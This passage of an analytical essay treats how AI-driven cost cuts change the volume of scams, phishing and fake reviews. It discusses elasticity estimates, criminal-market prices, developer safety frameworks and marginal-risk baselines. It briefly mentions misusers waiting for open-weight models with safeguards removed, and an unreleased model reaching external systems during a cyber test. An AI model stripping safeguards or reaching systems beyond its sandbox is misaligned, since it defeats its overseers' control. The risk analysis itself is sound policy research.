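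To get an elasticity from the drop, the analyst also needs the cost of working without the model. If that is twice the cost of working with it and attempts fall by 10 percent, ε is 0.15. But a scammer's costs barely rise if he switches to another chatbot within minutes, so an analyst who assumed a doubling would underestimate ε.

Bans last longer than outages. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, programmers there were less likely to release software in the first two business days, but their total number of actions on the code-sharing site GitHub showed no systematic change, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). A similar study of scams could also get different results depending on whether it counted messages or completed frauds.

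The closest thing to a test of how AI prices affect misuse is a study of fake reviews, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026). It analysed 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, where customers rate companies. It compared the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut prices, released a model or did both. The control group was reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, which are harder to fake.

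Relative to these verified reviews, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. Lerman and colleagues suspect that companies were faking bad reviews of their rivals. The effect came from new models, while price cuts alone had no clear effect. They found no significant change in the number of reviews. However, the two groups' review counts were already following different trends before the dates, so the comparison doesn't show whether volume rose.

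They conclude that producers of fake reviews care more about what a model can do than about what it costs. I think the price cuts were too small to support this. In August 2024, OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price and cut its output price by a third. A typical review has 33 words, so with a 200-token prompt the saving was about 0.07 cents per review. If the email account behind the review cost half a cent, as in the older prices that *Identity Amortization* uses, the cost of a fake review fell by 11 percent. At ε = 0.5, that means 6 percent more fake reviews. If one unverified review in twenty is fake, the total number of unverified reviews rises by 0.3 percent, too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

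A price cut would be a better test in scams where the model writes long conversations, because tokens make up more of the cost. Paywalls change the price more, but they may also make users easier to identify, as the Grok paywall did. An AI company could separate a paywall's effect from the general trend by introducing the paywall in some countries a few months before others.

Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow another comparison. Companies can refuse requests and close accounts on models they host, but not on a model running on someone else's computer. A release should therefore lower the cost of misuse that these companies block, such as sexual images of real people, by more than the cost of misuse they rarely detect, such as polishing a scam written as an ordinary sales email. Researchers could compare the two kinds of misuse before and after a release.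 They would have trouble dating the drop in cost, since misusers may wait weeks for someone to publish a version with the safeguards removed. Better open models also tend to arrive when hosted models are improving. But nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so researchers could track the response for years.

### An estimate from two languages

Scammers could write English cheaply before ChatGPT, because many of them knew some English and could copy old scripts. Writing in some other languages required a translator or a native speaker. If AI lowered the cost more in those languages, scam volume should have grown faster in them than in English.

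The following numbers are invented. Between two years, the cost per attempt falls tenfold in language A and twofold in language B, while volume rises by 60 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Assume that everything else would have changed volume by the same percentage in both. Subtracting B's growth from A's then removes g:

ε = (ln 1.6 − ln 1.2) / (ln 10 − ln 2) ≈ 0.18

Using either language alone gives a higher estimate, 0.20 from A and 0.26 from B, because it includes the growth of about 6 percent that would have happened anyway.

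The estimate is valid only if several things hold:

- No other cause favours one language. If a new phishing kit added 20 percent to volume in A and nothing in B, the true ε would be only 0.07.
- The tenfold and twofold falls apply to the whole cost per attempt, not just to writing. If the cost in A really fell fivefold, ε would be 0.31.
- The success probability changes by the same factor in both languages. If messages in A also became more convincing, the growth is partly a response to that.
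- Filters and reporting change equally in both, so that the counts capture a steady share of attempts or at least drift together.
- Scammers don't move from B to A. Say A started with 100 attempts and B with 1,000, and 20 of A's new attempts would otherwise have gone to B. Without the move, volume would have risen by 40 percent in A and 22 percent in B, and ε would be 0.09.
- Misusers in both languages respond to cost with the same ε.

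With data from twenty languages, an analyst could plot each language's growth in volume against its fall in cost and check whether the points lie near a line, which is impossible with only two.

### Phishing in Japanese

Japanese looks like a natural choice for language A. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan (2026) has published the number of phishing reports it receives each year.

| Year | Reports | Change from the year before |
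|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | |
| 2020 | 224,676 | +303% |
| 2021 | 526,504 | +134% |
| 2022 | 968,832 | +84% |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | +23% |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | +44% |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | +43% |

Phishing reports in Japan grew much faster in 2025 than APWG's worldwide count of phishing sites, which rose by about 1 percent. The two series count different things, since many people can report emails that lead to one site. But reports in Japan rose 17-fold in the three years up to 2022 and only 2.5-fold in the three years after, although ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The Japanese data would fail a test like Ibrahim and Zaki's false launches, because any of the three years before ChatGPT would have shown a bigger "effect" than 2025.

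Companies that sell email security see a larger role for AI. A Proofpoint executive told The Record that language models had removed the barrier that used to protect Japan (*Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*). Proofpoint counted 100 to 200 million scam emails a month worldwide before 2025 and more than 500 million in 2025, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). The Sun reports that 81.4 percent of the 240 million scam emails Proofpoint analysed that May targeted Japanese speakers.

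In Proofpoint's own data, the increase starts in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests it had other causes as well. eSecurity Planet's *Chinese Hackers Flood Japan with 580 Million Phishing Emails Using ‘CoGUI’ Kit* (2025) reports that one phishing kit, CoGUI, sent over 580 million emails to Japanese users from January to April 2025. That is about 145 million a month, perhaps a third to a half of the rise if the kit was new that year. Hijacked accounts also contributed. Japan's anti-phishing council links one June surge to mailboxes stolen from internet providers, according to emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes*.

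Cost can't have been the main language barrier in bulk phishing, since a $50 translation adds almost nothing to the cost of each of 580 million emails. If AI helped these phishers, it more likely did so by making their emails believable, which raises p. The two-language formula would then measure the response to p/C. The formula suits romance and investment scams better, because every reply in those scams has to be in the victim's language.

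Counts of Japanese-language email also overstate what people in Japan see. *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails* (Duncan, 2026) describes such messages arriving for at least a year at an English-language security blog's addresses. The blog's spam filters caught them easily.

Authorities in other countries report that scam messages are better written, which doesn't show that scammers attempt more scams. In Estonia, RIA's *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros* warns that poor grammar no longer gives scams away. NCSC-FI's *Weekly review* (2026) makes a similar point about Finnish. ChatGPT may not have caused the whole change. Three years before its release, The Star's *Isolated Iceland newly vulnerable to computer scams* (2019) reported that Iceland's unusual language no longer protected it. If the cost of writing Icelandic had mostly fallen by then, an analyst who dated the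 whole fall to 2022 would underestimate ε.

The best support for the idea behind this design comes from lawful writing. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares the share of AI-generated text in scientific papers before and after ChatGPT. The share grew fastest among the scientists who had the most to gain from help with English. This is evidence that a language barrier affects who uses AI, but it doesn't show whether those scientists wrote more papers.

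### Fees and delays set at random

A platform could avoid most of these problems by varying the cost experimentally. It might charge randomly chosen new accounts nothing, one cent or five cents for each message to a stranger, or make some wait a minute between messages. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in abusive messages can be attributed to the fee or the delay. Testing several fees would also show whether ε stays constant as the cost changes.

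Kraut and colleagues charged senders postage in a laboratory experiment, but their senders weren't criminals. On a real platform, criminals could move their messages from charged accounts to free ones, which would make the difference between the groups large even if total abuse hardly changed. Assigning the same fee to a whole country, or to all accounts that appear to have one owner, would reduce this problem.

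The platform also has to work out what the change costs a misuser. *Identity Amortization* draws on a study of fake Google accounts in which 58 percent of the abusive ones belonged to groups of five or more sharing a phone number. Suppose a platform's new rules double the price of a phone number from 14 to 28 cents, other costs total 10 cents per account, and the number of fake accounts falls by 10 percent. An analyst who assumes one account per number would calculate that the cost per account rose from 24 to 38 cents and that ε is 0.23. If five accounts share each number, the cost rose only from 12.8 to 15.6 cents, and ε is 0.53.

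### Prices in criminal markets

Misusers buy some of their inputs in markets that researchers can observe. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the source of the Cambridge figures on fake accounts, provides the largest set of such prices. Its index collects prices and stock levels from vendors who sell phone verifications, covering 546 platforms and 198 regions.

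The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index doesn't record sales, so it supplies C but not V. Its *Methodology* explains that the index weights each price by the number of verifications in stock, so the average can change even when no vendor changes a price. If vendors hold 900 verifications at 10 cents and 100 at a dollar, the average is 19 cents. If buyers then take 800 of the 10-cent ones, the average rises to 55 cents.

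A more basic difficulty is that estimating ε requires a price change that starts with the sellers. If sales rose by 30 percent (an invented figure) when WhatsApp prices rose by 15 percent before elections, the formula for ε would give −1.9, wrongly implying that higher prices increase sales. More buyers would have pushed up both the price and the quantity.

Two recent laws may help to estimate the elasticity. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used to verify fake accounts. Russia banned registering accounts for other people, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. WhatsApp shows the country of a user's number, so a scammer who wants to look British needs a British number there, but can use one from any country on Facebook. If the UK law makes British numbers more expensive,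 it should reduce scams from British WhatsApp accounts more than scams on Facebook. Comparing the two would remove trends that affect all fraud in Britain, but not the effect of a crackdown by WhatsApp itself.

Researchers can count sales in some markets. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) watched an invite-only Russian site that sells stolen browser profiles, which let a buyer log in as the victim. The site removes a profile once someone buys it, so they could count sales by checking which profiles disappeared. The average profile on offer cost $21.32, but the average profile sold cost $25.96. Although buyers did care about price, they preferred profiles from rich countries, which cost more. An analyst would therefore have to compare similar profiles at different prices to isolate the effect of price. When North American profiles became scarce, the share of European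 ones that sold rose from about 8 to 25 percent, which suggests that some buyers switched to other victims instead of giving up.

Leaked records are better still. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses the internal data of VDoS, a service that sold 915,000 denial-of-service attacks and earned over $597,000 in two years, or about 65 cents per attack. The records cover the periods before and after an intervention made it harder for customers to pay. They show exactly how many attacks VDoS carried out, but not how many customers switched to a rival, so the fall at one service could be much larger than the fall in attacks overall.

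### Calculation and expert judgement

An analyst can also calculate ε from the break-even rule without waiting for costs to change. Suppose the 10,000th most valuable target is worth $10 and the 20,000th is worth $6 (again, invented figures). Then η, the rate at which target value declines down the list, is 0.74, and ε is 1.4 without congestion or 0.58 when inboxes are full of scams.

The data would come from experiments like *Spamalytics* and from banks' records of what victims lost. Both describe people whom scammers already target, while ε depends on the people just below the cut-off. A large fall in cost would also lead scammers to target people far below it, for whom there are no observations. The method also assumes that misusers weigh costs and gains accurately, so it is of little use for harassment.

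Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each, first without AI and then with it, and revise their answers after a structured discussion. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from the ranges to get a distribution for the total risk. Because the experts estimate actors and attempts separately, their answers could give ε_N and ε_a if they also estimated the change in cost.

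Experts may agree only because they have read the same reports, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to check expert judgments against. One way to find out which experts to trust is to have them forecast figures due within months, such as the next count of scam texts in a given language, and score the forecasts.

### Responses over weeks and over years

Some of these designs measure the short-run elasticity, and others come closer to the long-run one. A two-hour outage is too short for anyone to set up a new scam compound, so any change in misuse comes almost entirely from people already doing it. A comparison of languages over three years also includes newcomers.

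In a simple model, misusers close a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap to their new volume each month. The elasticity after n months is then

ε(n) = ε(long run) × (1 − (1 − λ)^n)

If the long-run elasticity is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, an analyst would measure an elasticity of 0.1 after one month, 0.37 after six months and 0.47 after a year. The past takedowns suggest that misusers who rebuild can adjust faster than this, but they provide no estimate of λ for newcomers.

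The model fails if a new tool causes a burst of activity that fades. Lerman and colleagues found that the surge in reviews peaked about three days after the events they studied and then declined. Someone who measured only the week of the surge could overestimate the lasting response.

### What data the estimates need

Most of the missing numbers exist inside companies.

| Holder | What it can count | What it usually publishes |
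|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests, accounts, spending, refusals, bans | Case studies of misusers it has caught |
| Mail providers | Messages before and after filtering, opens, clicks | Occasional totals of blocked mail |
| Telephone carriers | Calls and texts, caller numbers, blocked traffic | Some totals of blocked calls and texts |
| Banks | Payments, frozen transfers, mule accounts, claims by victims | Fraud totals, often through trade bodies |

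AI developers, banks and phone carriers each see only part of a scam. An AI developer may see a draft message without knowing whether anyone sent it, and a bank sees the payment but perhaps not the message that led to it. Lu and Butler used data from Reddit because privacy rules, encryption and regulation make carriers' data largely unavailable to researchers.

The public counts are often too coarse to match with an outage or a price cut. APWG reported 317,940 phishing sites in May 2026 and 425,808 in June, a 34 percent jump that the quarterly total mostly hides. Even monthly figures can't show which day a rise began.

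A minimal shared dataset would need no names and no message texts. For each week, language, channel and type of misuse, it would contain:

- attempts before filtering, messages delivered, and messages opened or answered
- the estimated number of separate actors, so that newcomers can be told apart from busier old hands
- confirmed frauds and the money lost
- the price of an account, of delivery and of AI output
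- the dates of changes to filters, reporting forms and definitions

Mail providers and carriers could make their counts much more useful by keeping an old filter running on a small random sample of traffic, without letting it block anything. If the old filter flags 10 percent more messages than a year ago and the new one flags 60 percent more, much of the apparent growth probably comes from better detection. The old filter will miss new kinds of scam, so someone should also check a random sample of messages by hand. The series should start well before November 2022, because the false-launch test requires several earlier years of data.

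## Putting the volume term into a marginal-risk assessment

A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait years for such data, but it can give volume its own term in the assessment and try a range of values for ε. Some risk modellers already include a volume term, though they don't connect it to cost.

### Risk models that count attempts

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray and colleagues build each model from four factors that their experts estimate (actors, attempts, success and damage) and report the volume uplift separately.

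The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments with phishing emails to a state's hackers stealing weapons designs. To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two hacking tests. Cybench contains puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them.

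Human experts answered these questions for only one scenario, a ransomware attack in which criminals steal and lock up the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand payment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part gave estimates for five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

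Volume uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. This was true for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks the team used. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the hypothetical model is probably now the better guide.

The number of attempts per actor was never the biggest contributor to the change in risk. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. The human experts thought AI could automate much of a ransomware gang's technical work, but they also questioned whether a gang would want to carry out that many more attacks. Some pointed out that a newcomer has to join an established gang, and that one gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't lower.

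The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Volume is therefore among the least certain parts of these models. The phishing result is also based entirely on simulated experts' estimates.

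The volume estimates also depend on test scores rather than cost. If a model's price fell by 90 percent and its scores stayed the same, the estimated number of attacks wouldn't change. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither test measures how well a model deceives people, which makes the tests a poor fit for phishing. They also left out how defenders would react, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

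In their separate paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Rodriguez and colleagues that measures cost. Experts identify every step that uses at least 10 percent of an attack's resources, and the researchers measure how much AI lowers the cost of each one. This amounts to estimating the cost share s and the saving k for each step, which would supply the change in cost that SaferAI's models lack. If the cost of an attack fell fivefold and experts expected twice as many attacks, ε would be ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43.

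### What developers' thresholds cover

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Large-scale fraud is not a separate category. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion risks outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures can stop individual scammers, but they don't set a level of expected fraud that would delay a release.

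OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test.

Meta came closer to covering fraud. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. But a model crossed the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that makes an existing scam five times cheaper could hardly do that, because scammers can already run the scam without it. The framework's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses a different test: whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a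 scenario. A large fall in cost could meet that test, if Meta chose to measure it.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. A comparable limit for fraud might be a number of victims or a sum of money lost per year. A price cut could then push a model over the limit even if its capabilities stayed the same. Developers are far from setting such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

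### The full harm ratio

Existing efficacy tests are still useful once the volume term is added. Let w be the chance that an attempt works once the target has seen it, and x the share of attempts that targets see. The success probability p is then x × w, and the harm ratio becomes

H1/H0 = (C0/C1)^ε × (w1/w0) × (x1/x0) × (D1/D0)

The first factor is the volume uplift. A test in which every participant sees the message measures only the second factor. The third, x, corrects for exposure, and the last corrects for any change in the average damage per success. If an experiment counts successes per message sent to real inboxes, its result already includes x, so applying the exposure correction again would count it twice.

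Suppose a model cuts the cost per attempt to a fifth and doubles the chance that a message works once it is seen, while damage per success stays the same. The last column is for a recipient whose inbox was half scams before the change and who reads a fixed number of messages at random.

| ε | Attempts, as a multiple of before | Harm, if targets see the same share of attempts | Harm, in the congested inbox |
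|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |

An assessment that holds volume fixed includes only the first row. In the last row, the number of scams rises from 50 to 250 while the number of honest messages stays at 50. Scams rise from half of what she reads to five sixths, so she sees 1.67 times as many, and each is twice as likely to work. Even if scams filled her whole inbox, she would see only twice as many as before, so harm from successful scams could rise at most fourfold. The honest mail she misses would be an additional loss.

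The table assumes that senders respond only to cost. Under the break-even rule they respond to p/C, so a higher success probability also brings more attempts. Ignoring congestion, volume then rises by a factor of 10^ε instead of 5^ε, and harm rises by factors of 3.2, 6.3 and 20 at the three positive elasticities.

Which version to use depends on how ε was estimated. An ε from a change in postage measures the response to cost alone, so the analyst has to add the response to better messages. An ε estimated from the growth of scams since ChatGPT may already include both. Suppose cost fell fivefold, success doubled and attempts tripled. Dividing ln 3 by ln 5 gives an ε of 0.68, but using it in the p/C formula counts the response to better messages twice and predicts 4.8 times as many attempts instead of three. Because p/C rose tenfold, the right ε for that formula is ln 3 divided by ln 10, or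 0.48.

Expert estimates can contain the same error. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate might attract more actors. An expert who raised the number of actors for that reason has already included the volume response.

Damage per success may also change, because attackers can target poorer people when attempts are cheaper. In the example with ε = 0.5, suppose the added targets lose half as much on average as the original ones. Total losses would then rise to 3.2 times their original level instead of 4.5 times.

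Judging how serious a ratio is also requires knowing the baseline amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For fraud, doubling the phishing losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would add $216 million, while a 5 percent rise in losses from investment scams would add about $430 million.

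### Which world to compare with

The formula needs a starting cost, C0, and the choice of C0 can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with a world that already has the most risk-enabling models available. If an attempt costs $1 without AI, 20 cents with the cheapest existing model and 19 cents with a new one, the new model cuts the cost by 81% from the first baseline but only 5% from the second.

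| ε | Rise in attempts, compared with no AI | Rise in attempts, compared with existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 129% | 3% |
| 1 | 426% | 5% |

The middle column shows the combined effect of all the models, and the right-hand column shows what the new model adds. An assessment that reports either figure without naming the baseline is nearly useless.

Developers increasingly use their rivals as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks did so, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change publicly,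 and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contained a similar provision.

OpenAI also compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with others before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes tests against DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, among others. Because these tests measured capabilities, a model that matched its rivals on every test but cost a tenth as much to run would appear to add no risk, even though it could considerably lower the cost per attempt.

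Comparing a model with a rival's also assumes that misusers would use the rival's model instead. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that misusers know the rival's model can do what they want, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition matters if, say, one model writes convincing messages and another clones voices.

Grok shows how badly these conditions can fail. It produced far more undressed images than the leading undressing sites, probably because it was so much easier to use. A comparison of capabilities might still have found that Grok added little, because those sites existed long before January 2026. C0 should therefore include both the money and the effort an attempt would take for the people who might make it. Even if a model is free to download, finding it and setting it up may take a lot of effort for somebody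 who has never installed one.

### Judging releases one at a time or together

The case for judging each release separately is that a company controls only its own model. If scammers can already buy the same help elsewhere for 20 cents, withholding a 19-cent model prevents few scams and deprives honest users of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view of open models that only reproduce abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and recommends lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. Attributing the total increase in harm to every company would also count the same harm repeatedly. If five equal models together raise harm from 1 to 4.5, and each company reports the full increase of 3.5, the reports add up to 17.5.

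But separate assessments can each find almost no effect while the total rises substantially. If five models each cut the cost from $1 to 20 cents, it stays at 20 cents unless all five are removed. Five analysts, each assessing one model, could therefore correctly report no effect on volume, even though at ε = 0.5 the five models together have more than doubled it.

Independent risks behave in a similar way. *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept as an excuse for unacceptable risk-taking, and one comment on it gives the example of three developers who each independently have an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Together they have a 99.2 percent chance of causing at least one. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96 percent, so that developer's marginal risk is about 3 percentage points, even though it would pose an 80 percent risk alone.

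Small improvements can add up unnoticed too. If each release lowers the cost per attempt by 10 percent from the previous one, then at ε = 0.5 each adds only about 5 percent to volume, but after twenty releases volume has nearly tripled. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk, which is what a constant percentage rise with each release produces. For cheap text, the growth has a limit because the savings run out once generation is a small part of the cost. Agents that take over more of the work could prolong it.

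Companies can make the problem worse by counting models that rivals have not yet released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, since the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold each operator liable.

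For fraud, the joint figure, which counts all the models together, is the better starting point because most of the fall in cost comes from having many cheap models rather than from any one of them. A company can report it alongside its own model's contribution, using the same dated baseline each time so that readers can see how twenty small increases add up. The single-release figure is still the right one for predicting what would happen if only that company held back its model.

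To divide the total rise in harm between companies, an assessor could use the Shapley value, which Murray and colleagues use to divide a change in risk between its four factors. It averages what each model adds over every order in which the models could arrive. With three equally cheap models, whichever arrives first accounts for the whole rise and the others add nothing. Each model comes first in a third of the orders, so if harm rises from 1 to 4.5, each is assigned a third of the rise, or about 1.2. These shares divide responsibility and do not predict how much harm would fall if one model disappeared.

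Open-weight releases need separate treatment because nobody can take them back. If all the 20-cent models run on company servers, the companies could later agree on stricter checks that push a scammer's cost back towards $1. Once a downloadable model offers the same help for 20 cents, such an agreement can't raise the cost much above that. An open release can therefore leave today's volume unchanged and still remove the best chance of reducing it later.

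### Whether existing defences cancel the added volume

In their framework, Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence of marginal risk given existing defences. A sceptic could take this to mean that cheaper scam messages add no risk until someone shows that they get past today's spam filters, browser warnings and bank checks. On this view, a filter that blocks a crude message will also block a million copies of it, so the number sent doesn't matter.

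Defences stop only a share of attempts. If a filter lets one scam in 100 through, a fivefold rise in scams sent means a fivefold rise in scams delivered, even if no message is any better at evading the filter. Some messages, such as the AI-written emails in the German university experiment, hardly need to evade anything.

A fall in cost raises deliveries by less if defences catch a larger share of attempts as volume grows. Filters that look for repeated wording or sender names may do this. Suppose attempts rise by ε percent for each one percent fall in cost, and the share that gets through falls by δ percent for each one percent rise in attempts. A one percent fall in cost then raises the number delivered by (1 − δ) × ε percent. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, a fivefold fall in cost raises deliveries by 50 percent instead of 124 percent. At δ = 1, deliveries don't rise at all.

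Defences that rely on people can instead make harm grow faster than the number of attempts. Suppose a bank's fraud team can review 1,000 payments a day and stops 90 percent of the fraudulent ones it reviews. If 1,000 fraudulent payments come in, 100 get through. If a fivefold fall in cost at ε = 0.5 raises the number to 2,236, the team still stops 900 and the other 1,336 get through. Fraud attempts have little more than doubled, but successful frauds have risen 13-fold. The bank could hire more reviewers, but part of the harm would then appear as higher spending on defence.

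The assessment needs to measure the share of AI-written emails that gets past a filter at two or more volumes, not just whether one email gets through. Ideally, it would test both the defences in use now and those that defenders could realistically add within a year. SaferAI's models leave out defenders' reactions, so they may overestimate the harm where filters improve quickly and underestimate it where a fixed number of people have to deal with every case.

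### Reporting a range

Nobody has a good estimate of ε for AI misuse, so an analyst should use a range rather than a single number. For misuse meant to make money, 0.2 to 1 is a reasonable working range, given the evidence from booters and advertising mail, though the true value could lie outside it. The analyst should also say which type of misuse the range covers, over what period, and whether it applies to attempts sent, attempts seen or money lost.

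For romance scams, the earlier estimates put the fall in cost per attempt between a quarter, if AI lets each worker handle twice as many targets, and 44 percent. If AI also raises the success probability by 25 percent and damage per success stays the same, harm rises by 25 percent with volume fixed. Letting volume respond to the lower cost, over the range for ε, puts the rise between 32 and 123 percent. This range is more informative than the 25 percent because it shows how much the estimate depends on the volume response, which is unmeasured.

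Averaging ε before calculating harm underestimates the harm, because harm rises at an increasing rate as ε grows. If 0.2, 0.5 and 1 are equally likely in the fivefold example, average harm is 5.7 times the old level, but using the average ε of 0.57 gives 5.0 times. An assessment can avoid this error by drawing many values of ε, as SaferAI's simulations do for their own factors, and averaging the resulting harm.

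ε doesn't always matter. For bulk spam, where free text lowers the cost per attempt by about 5 percent, the whole range from 0.2 to 1 changes volume by only 1 to 5 percent. An analyst would learn more by testing whether better wording raises the success probability.

When a company has set a limit on harm, it can work out the elasticity at which a model would reach it. If T is the largest acceptable harm ratio and exposure stays the same, the critical value is

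ε* = ln(T / (w1/w0 × D1/D0)) / ln(C0/C1)

In the fivefold example, with success doubled, ε* is 0.25 for a limit of 3 and 0.57 for a limit of 5. Both values lie inside the plausible range for ε, so the decision depends on ε. A limit of 1.5 doesn't require an estimate of ε, because the doubled success rate alone exceeds it. A limit of 5 doesn't require one either in the inbox that was half scams, because harm there can't rise more than fourfold.

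Other decisions involve weighing the harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose scams of one kind cost victims $10 million a year without the model. With open access, the cost per attempt falls fivefold. If the company checks the identity of bulk users, the cost per attempt falls only 2.5-fold, but the checks cost the company and its honest customers $10 million a year. In both cases, the success rate per attempt doubles.

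| ε | Yearly losses, open access | Yearly losses, with checks | Losses prevented | Net benefit of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $28 million | $24 million | $4 million | −$6 million |
| 0.5 | $45 million | $32 million | $13 million | +$3 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | +$40 million |

The checks are worth their $10 million cost only if ε is above about 0.42. An assessment that held volume fixed would conclude that they prevent nothing and waste the money. Research that narrowed the range for ε to between 0.5 and 1 would settle the decision, but narrowing it to between 0.3 and 0.6 would not, because that range includes 0.42.

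If the company has to decide before anyone does that research, it can compare the worst outcomes. Adding unnecessary checks wastes about $6 million a year, whereas leaving them out could cost a net $40 million, which favours the checks unless a low ε is much more likely than a high one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a more thorough version called Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks to test each option against many plausible futures, using several measures of success. They also warn that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that nobody can put a price on. This is a serious problem for harassment and a smaller one for fraud.

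Raising the price of the model is usually a weaker measure. If model fees make up a tenth of what an AI-assisted attempt costs, doubling them raises the cost per attempt by 10 percent and cuts volume by about 5 percent at ε = 0.5. Honest customers would also pay double. A charge or delay for creating many accounts would affect scammers more if accounts make up a larger share of their costs.

The figures in the table also depend on scammers having no equally cheap model to switch to. If they have one, they can use it to avoid the checks, and the company spends $10 million to prevent almost nothing. The checks would then be worth their cost only if the other model's company introduced them too, so a regulator deciding for both companies could reach a different decision from a company deciding alone.

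A company that runs the model on its own servers can also release it with the checks in place, then remove them in a few countries first. If scams rise much faster there than elsewhere, the company can put the checks back and will have learned something about ε. It can't do this with a model that people have already downloaded.
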